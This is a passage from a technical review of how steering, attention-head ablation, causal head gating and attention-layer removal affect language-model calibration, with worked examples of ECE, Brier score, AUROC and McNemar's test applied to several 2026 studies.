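On NQOpen, raising the steering strength from 0.6 to 0.8 left ECE almost unchanged but worsened the Brier score by 0.011, so either resolution fell or the calibration errors became more uneven. Llama's accuracy on NQOpen is about 0.255, according to the temperature-scaling estimate. If that is right, giving every answer a confidence of 0.255 would produce a Brier score of 0.190, better than any of the steering results.

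Results from a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, cast some doubt on the idea that ablation works where the signal is concentrated. Nine of its ten strongest components were the same for PopQA and NQOpen, but mean ablation reduced ECE from 0.647 to 0.155 on PopQA and only from 0.626 to 0.615 on NQOpen. Perhaps ablation sets confidence to a level that depends on the substituted averages, and this level happens to be near the accuracy in some cases but not in others. Reporting the average stated confidence after each ablation would help test this.

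A researcher can also get a low ECE without changing the model's components. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into a better estimate, brought Llama's ECE on PopQA down to 0.008. Zhao and colleagues say they did not aim to outperform such methods, which need labelled answers. But as long as the curve rises, Platt scaling can't change how the answers rank by confidence. An intervention inside the model could change that ranking, and measuring the effect requires a score for the ranking.

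### AUROC

The usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, 0.5 means confidence is uninformative, and a value below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to have higher confidence. Conmy and colleagues also used the area under an ROC curve to measure how well ACDC separated correct edges from incorrect ones.

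In the worked example, the clean model gives 45 right and 5 wrong answers a confidence of 0.9, and 25 right and 25 wrong answers a confidence of 0.5. There are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 of them, and 850 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (1,125 + 425)/2,100, or 0.74. Ablation A, which only raises confidence, leaves the AUROC at 0.74. Ablation B, which gives every answer the same confidence, reduces it to 0.5.

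AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it does not measure calibration. It does depend on whether higher confidence goes with correct answers. Swapping the clean model's two confidence levels lowers AUROC to 0.26 but leaves resolution unchanged.

### Lowering confidence only where an answer looks wrong

*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports ECE and AUROC for a more selective intervention, tested on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Gemma3-4B with mathematics problems. Each model writes its reasoning and answer, then "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it is confident. Confidence is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

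Between the answer and the "yes" or "no" come six fixed tokens that label the field. Li and colleagues intervene at these tokens, so the answer can't change. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* gives a reason to look there, with evidence that models form an estimate of confidence near the answer and read it out later. The method works like this:

1. A probe reads the model's internal vector at one of the six tokens, in a middle layer, and estimates the probability s that a confident answer is wrong.
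2. If s is below 0.5, nothing changes.
3. Otherwise, the output of each attention head in the next four layers is multiplied by 1 + (g − 1)s, where g is a number learned for that head.

A g of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a g above 1 amplifies it. A g of 0 would amount to zero ablation if the probe were certain. Training adjusts g so that the model changes "yes" to "no" when it marks its confidence in wrong answers, with a penalty for reducing confidence in right answers too much.

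Li and colleagues count both effects. The last two columns below give the share of wrong answers, and of right answers, whose "yes" became "no". All figures are percentages from 5,000 problems that they did not use for training.

| | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers corrected to "no" | Right answers damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no intervention | 21.9 | 66.5 | – | – |
| Qwen, last token | 11.7 | 90.3 | 82.2 | 10.8 |
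| Qwen, first five tokens | 9.2 | 91.1 | 63.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemma, no intervention | 26.3 | 76.8 | – | – |
| Gemma, last token | 16.9 | 81.7 | 52.5 | 11.6 |
| Gemma, first five tokens | 23.6 | 82.1 | 9.5 | 0.7 |
| Gemma, first five tokens, answer only | 17.3 | 79.5 | 40.4 | 6.1 |

"Corrected" refers to the confidence, since the wrong answer stays wrong. Suppose that 75 of 100 answers marked "yes" are right, which is roughly what Qwen's original ECE implies. Intervening at the last token changes the mark to "no" on about 21 of the 25 wrong answers and 8 of the 75 right ones, so 94 per cent of the answers still marked "yes" are right. Intervening at the first five tokens changes the mark on about 16 wrong answers and 4 right ones, which leaves 89 per cent. Intervening at the first five tokens gives the lower ECE, but someone who acts only on answers marked "yes" might prefer intervening at the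 last token.

The rise in Qwen's AUROC from 66.5 to 90.3 is the strongest result. Applying an increasing function to the original confidences could not have produced it, so the intervention did more than lower the model's confidence overall.

For Gemma, in the last row of the table, Li and colleagues also restricted attention after the probe's layer, so that the six tokens could draw on the answer but not on the problem or the reasoning. This improved ECE from 23.6 to 17.3 per cent but worsened AUROC from 82.1 to 79.5. The restricted version corrected four times as many wrong answers, but its confidence ranked answers slightly less well. With 5,000 problems, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.6 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the fall in AUROC.

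ECE can stay almost the same even when the ranking of answers by confidence changes a lot. When Li and colleagues intervened only at Qwen's third token, ECE rose from 21.9 to 22.7 per cent and almost no "yes" became "no". But AUROC dropped from 66.5 to 38.2, so wrong answers now tended to have higher confidence than right ones.

The results also show that a model can have information about its own errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Miao and Ungar (2026) found in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that calibration and verbalized confidence correspond to perpendicular directions in a model's internal vectors. This could explain why suppressing a general confidence signal, as Zhao and colleagues did, doesn't necessarily help a model separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

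The experiment is weaker evidence about what the attention heads do. Li and colleagues trained the probe on answers labelled right or wrong, so much of the gain in AUROC may come from the probe's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Using the probe's score directly as the confidence would help test this. If that gave a similar AUROC, the rescaled heads might only be passing the probe's estimate to the output, and the result would not show that the heads cause the overconfidence.

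## Removing attention heads and layers from models that answer multiple-choice questions

The interventions on verbalized confidence left the models' answers unchanged. Two studies from 2026 ablate attention while a model chooses between given options, which can change both its answers and its confidence. One switches off a few attention heads to reduce overconfidence, and the other removes whole attention layers to make models cheaper to run. Both report accuracy alongside ECE, and both found cases of overconfident guessing.

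### How causal head gating works

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, call their method CoCHI, for class-oriented causal head intervention. It builds on causal head gating, which Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Causal Head Gating*. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a head's output, so closing it completely amounts to zero ablation. The method works like this:

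1. Give every attention head a gate, and freeze the model's own weights.
2. Adjust all the gates together to minimize log loss on a set of target texts.
3. Starting from these gates, continue the fitting with a weak pressure that pushes every gate towards 1.
4. Go back to the gates from step 2 and continue with a weak pressure towards 0 instead.
5. Compare the two final values of each gate.

If a gate stays high even under pressure to close, the head is "facilitating", because the model predicts the target worse without it. If a gate stays low even under pressure to open, the head is "interfering". If a gate follows the pressure in both directions, the head is "irrelevant". Step 2 alone could not identify irrelevant heads, because their gates don't affect the log loss and might be high by chance.

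Ablating one head at a time can mislead researchers when another head does the same job. Fitting the gates together helps, because the pressure to close should shut one of the two gates and leave the other open. But which gate stays open can vary from run to run, so a label from a single run is weak evidence about what a head does. Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting with ten random seeds. In Llama-3.1-8B, on commonsense questions, 60 per cent of heads were facilitating in at least one run but only 19 per cent in all ten. For interfering heads, the figures were 22 per cent and 0.6 per cent.

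### From four groups of answers to ten heads

Ren and colleagues sort a model's answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether the confidence is at least 0.5. For each group, they take up to ten questions and fit a separate set of gates, using the model's own answer as the target. The facilitating heads for confident errors are therefore the heads the model needs to give those wrong answers.

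A head can count as needed even if removing it barely raises the loss. In the paper's formula, closing a fully open gate changes the penalty by at most 0.8 divided by the number of heads. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so a head's gate should stay open if closing it would raise the average log loss by more than about 0.0008 nats. With only ten questions in each group, many heads could exceed this threshold by chance.

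The method then combines the list of heads that facilitate confident errors with the list of heads that do not facilitate confident right answers. It ranks them by the higher of their two gate values and switches off the top few for every question. To choose how many, Ren and colleagues tried every number from 1 to 20 and took the one that gave the lowest ECE without reducing accuracy by more than 1 per cent. They recommend six to eight heads in the main text, but the appendix gives eight for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B and ten for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

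This ranking has an odd consequence. A head that harms confident right answers has a low gate in both fits, so it comes near the bottom of the list and will probably stay switched on. The heads near the top either facilitate confident errors or have gates that are high only under pressure to open. Ren and colleagues call the latter "interfering", but they match the heads that Nam and colleagues call irrelevant. (This follows the paper's description of the two fits. Its formula gives the pressures the opposite signs.)

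### Six ways of choosing the heads

Ren and colleagues compared their final selection with five others on MMLU, using LLaMA-3.1-8B. Without ablation, the model gets about 60 per cent of the questions right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCHI's final selection | 0.612 | 0.049 | 0.661 |
| All that facilitate confident errors | 0.204 | 0.475 | 0.679 |
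| All that do not facilitate confident right answers | 0.239 | 0.152 | 0.391 |
| Only those labelled "interfering" for confident right answers | 0.427 | 0.069 | 0.496 |
| Both lists combined, without ranking | 0.219 | 0.385 | 0.604 |
| Random control | 0.211 | 0.433 | 0.644 |

The last column is an upper limit on mean confidence, because the ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. When Ren and colleagues switched off all the heads that facilitate confident errors, accuracy fell slightly below chance, and mean confidence was at most about 0.68. It was probably close to that limit. Confidence can't be below 0.25 with four options, so a model that is right about 20 per cent of the time at every level of confidence is overconfident in every bin. Its ECE therefore equals the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

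This is overconfident guessing, like ablation D in the worked example, though less extreme. The model may have been about as confident as it was under CoCHI's final selection, but its answers were no better than chance. A likely reason is that a model needs many of the same heads for confident wrong answers as for confident right ones, since both require it to read the question, compare the options and produce a letter. Fitting gates to the errors alone doesn't separate the heads that cause errors from the heads the model needs for any answer.

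Switching off all the heads that do not contribute to confident correct answers also reduced accuracy to about chance, but mean confidence was at most 0.39. Accuracy was nearly the same after both ablations, so only the ECE reflects how much lower confidence was after this one.

Removing the heads labelled "interfering" shows the opposite problem. The model lost about 17 percentage points of accuracy, but its ECE was only 0.069. Its mean confidence must have been between 0.36 and 0.50, so confidence had fallen roughly in line with accuracy. By ECE alone, this ablation looks almost as good as the final selection, especially since the ECE varied by 0.049 between runs.

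### Was the random control fair?

Ren and colleagues describe the random control as "size-matched" but don't state its size. It probably matches one of the larger sets, because removing ten random heads out of 1,024 should rarely reduce a model to guessing. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, the study of attention layers by Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), supports this. They removed four whole attention layers, or 128 heads, from the closely related Llama-3 8B, and it still got 82 per cent of a set of easy science questions right, the same as before.

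The comparison therefore shows that removing many heads at random is harmful, but not that CoCHI's ten heads are special. A better control would switch off random sets of up to 20 heads and use the same rule to choose the set that gives the lowest ECE while reducing accuracy by no more than 1 per cent. Some random sets would probably lower the ECE too, and the search would find them.

Ren and colleagues also measured ECE separately within two of the four groups. When every answer in a group is wrong, accuracy is zero and ECE equals the mean confidence; when every answer is right, ECE is one minus the mean confidence. The method targets confident errors, but ECE improved more among right answers given with low confidence, by 0.10 on MMLU. If the groups come from the unmodified model's answers, part of both changes could be regression to the mean, because questions selected for unusually high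 or low confidence will tend to have less extreme confidence after almost any disturbance to the model.

### Comparison with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence without changing any answer, is the natural rival to CoCHI. The results for LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU, with the spread between runs, are:

| | Temperature scaling | CoCHI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.601 ± 0.006 | 0.612 ± 0.063 |
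| ECE | 0.057 ± 0.004 | 0.049 ± 0.009 |
| Log loss | 0.521 ± 0.014 | 0.517 ± 0.024 |
| Brier | 0.194 ± 0.007 | 0.174 ± 0.001 |

The 0.008 difference in ECE is small compared with its uncertainty. Ren and colleagues don't give the number of runs or test questions for this comparison, but most of their accuracies are multiples of 1/1,500, which would fit three runs of 500 questions. The difference would then have a standard error of about 0.006. Sampling error would also account for much of both ECE values, because even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.04 on 500 questions, assuming ten bins and confidence spread evenly from 0.2 to 1.

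The result also depends on the confidence threshold that separates the four groups. Ren and colleagues used 0.5 and tried five other values on MMLU. CoCHI's ECE ranged from 0.056 to 0.071 across those five values and was worse than temperature scaling's at four of them.

The consistency of the results is better evidence. CoCHI had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on all five datasets with both LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. But CoCHI has an advantage on this measure, because the number of heads was chosen to minimize ECE, while temperature scaling normally minimizes log loss. It would be fairer to fit a temperature to the ablated model as well, so that both models are calibrated in the same way before they are compared.

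The paper does not specify which form of the Brier score it uses, but it must be the top-label form, because CoCHI's score is too low for the multiclass form. If a wrong answer ranks first, the true answer has a probability of at most 0.5, so the multiclass score for that question is at least 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. With 38.8 per cent of answers wrong, the average multiclass score would be at least 0.194, but CoCHI's score is 0.174.

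The Brier score appears to be the strongest evidence for CoCHI. The difference in accuracy changes the uncertainty term by only about 0.002, and the calibration errors are small. Most of the 0.019 improvement would therefore have to come from higher resolution, which a single temperature is unlikely to produce.

However, the log loss hardly differs, and the two scores for temperature scaling don't match the pattern in the paper's other results, where Brier scores between 0.187 and 0.199 come with a log loss of at least 0.55. Here a Brier score of 0.194 comes with a log loss of 0.521, so one of these figures may be a misprint. For Gemma and Mistral, the Brier score on MMLU improved by only about 0.003. AUROC would show directly whether the ablation improved the ranking of answers by confidence.

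### Removing whole attention layers

Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from five models with 32 or 36 layers each: Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, and Qwen-3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Removing an attention layer has the same effect as zero-ablating all its heads, because either way the layer adds nothing to the residual stream. Tropeano and colleagues kept the MLP layers because earlier work had found that removing those harms models much more.

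They chose the layers in three steps:

1. Run the model on eight passages of web text, each 2,048 tokens long.
2. For each attention layer, measure the cosine similarity between the vectors that enter it and the vectors that leave it. This is 1 if they point in the same direction.
3. Remove the layer with the highest similarity, then the next highest, and so on, testing the model after each removal.

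If a layer adds a vector that is perpendicular to the residual stream and one tenth as long, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after the layer is 0.995, so the layer counts as unimportant. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it also doesn't measure the model's output, and a small change in the stream can still have a large effect on the model's confidence. In the models other than Qwen, the method mostly removed later layers first.

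The tests covered eight datasets, including science questions, yes-or-no questions and judgements about whether a review is positive. Tropeano and colleagues computed the ECE with ten bins but did not report KL divergence, log loss or a Brier score. They found that removing layers could worsen calibration in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. Some cases show more than the overall count:

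| Model and dataset | Layers removed | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B, SST-2 | 0 | 0.899 | 0.088 |
| | 13 | 0.899 | 0.023 |
| | 14 | 0.763 | 0.066 |
| | 16 | 0.509 | 0.461 |
| Llama-2 7B, SST-2 | 0 | 0.494 | 0.250 |
| | 16 | 0.491 | 0.391 |
| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | 0 | 0.836 | 0.074 |
| | 13 | 0.731 | 0.022 |
| Llama-2 7B, Rotten Tomatoes | 0 | 0.623 | 0.080 |
| | 1 | 0.780 | 0.192 |

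SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes consist of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, so chance accuracy is about 0.5 on both. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

### When accuracy stays the same

When Tropeano and colleagues removed 13 attention layers from Qwen-3 4B, its accuracy on SST-2 stayed the same to three decimal places and its ECE fell by about three quarters. The model had probably been overconfident before the removal, when its mean confidence was as high as 0.987. Afterward, its mean confidence was between 0.876 and 0.922.

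Removing three more layers, for a total of 16, left the same model guessing overconfidently, with an accuracy of 0.509 and a mean confidence of probably about 0.97. Neither its accuracy nor its ECE with 13 layers removed predicted this. Llama-3 8B on SST-2 and Qwen-3 4B on Rotten Tomatoes ended up similarly, with accuracy near one half and an ECE of about 0.4.

Llama-2 was at chance on SST-2 even before the ablation, so accuracy had little room to fall. Its accuracy was exactly 0.491 at 15 of the 16 stages of removal, which suggests that it gave nearly every review the same label. Over the 16 removals, the ECE rose from 0.250 to 0.391 while accuracy barely changed, so the model became more confident in an answer that no longer depended on the review.

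### When ECE points the wrong way

Mistral lost about ten percentage points of accuracy on BoolQ after 13 removals, while its ECE fell from 0.074 to 0.022. Confidence fell along with ability, as it did in LLaMA-3.1-8B when Ren and colleagues switched off the "interfering" heads. The Brier score would probably have shown the damage, because its uncertainty term rose from 0.137 to 0.197 while its reliability term probably fell by only about 0.005. Only a large improvement in resolution could have offset this.

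On Rotten Tomatoes, by contrast, removing one layer raised Llama-2's accuracy from 0.623 to 0.780 but more than doubled its ECE. The model probably became more accurate without becoming more confident. If it was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was its accuracy minus its ECE, 0.780 − 0.192 = 0.588. The same subtraction gives between 0.586 and 0.613 after each of the first nine removals, although accuracy varied from 0.662 to 0.780. ECE rose and fell with accuracy because confidence stayed near 0.6.

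Here too, the Brier score would probably have moved in the opposite direction to ECE. With two options, the top-label score is half the multiclass score, so it is safe to compare even when accuracy changes. If resolution stayed the same and the calibration errors were fairly even, the removal lowered the score by about 0.03. A temperature below 1 could then correct much of the underconfidence.

Removing the same layer made no difference to Llama-2's accuracy on SST-2, which asks almost the same question about similar reviews, so the gain on Rotten Tomatoes does not show that the layer was harmful in general. The model may have been biased towards one label under the Rotten Tomatoes prompt, and removing the layer may have shifted its outputs enough to offset that bias. Tropeano and colleagues used only one prompt for each dataset, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the layer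 from the effect of the wording.

They recommend monitoring both calibration and accuracy to decide when to stop removing layers. ECE alone would be a poor stopping rule, because it would have allowed the removals that damaged Mistral and rejected the one that helped Llama-2.

### Counting the answers that change

An ablation can change a model's answers without changing its accuracy. If it makes 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same but 100 answers have changed. Qwen-3 4B got the same number of SST-2 reviews right before and after losing 13 layers, but they may not have been the same reviews. Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, therefore count changed answers alongside KL divergence when they evaluate compressed models.

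Tropeano and colleagues don't report this count, but their significance tests sometimes put a lower limit on it. They used McNemar's test, which compares b, the number of right answers that became wrong, with c, the number of wrong answers that became right. In its usual form, the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level if

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) > 3.84

With two options, every changed answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so b + c is the total number of changes. After 14 removals, Llama-2's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes had fallen from 0.623 to 0.583, a net loss of about 42 correct answers out of 1,066. This loss was not significant under the test, so b + c must have been at least 41² / 3.84, or about 438. At least four in ten answers had therefore changed, although accuracy had fallen by only four percentage points.

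KL divergence puts an upper limit on the number of confident answers that can change. Suppose the clean model gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The smallest change that removes the first option's lead makes both 0.5, which gives a divergence of 0.368 nats. If the mean divergence over a set of such questions is 0.01 nats, at most 2.7 per cent of the answers can have changed. But if the clean probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, a divergence of 0.005 nats is enough to remove the lead, so the same mean would allow every answer to change. A count of changed answers is therefore most useful when the researcher also reports the clean model's confidence in each.
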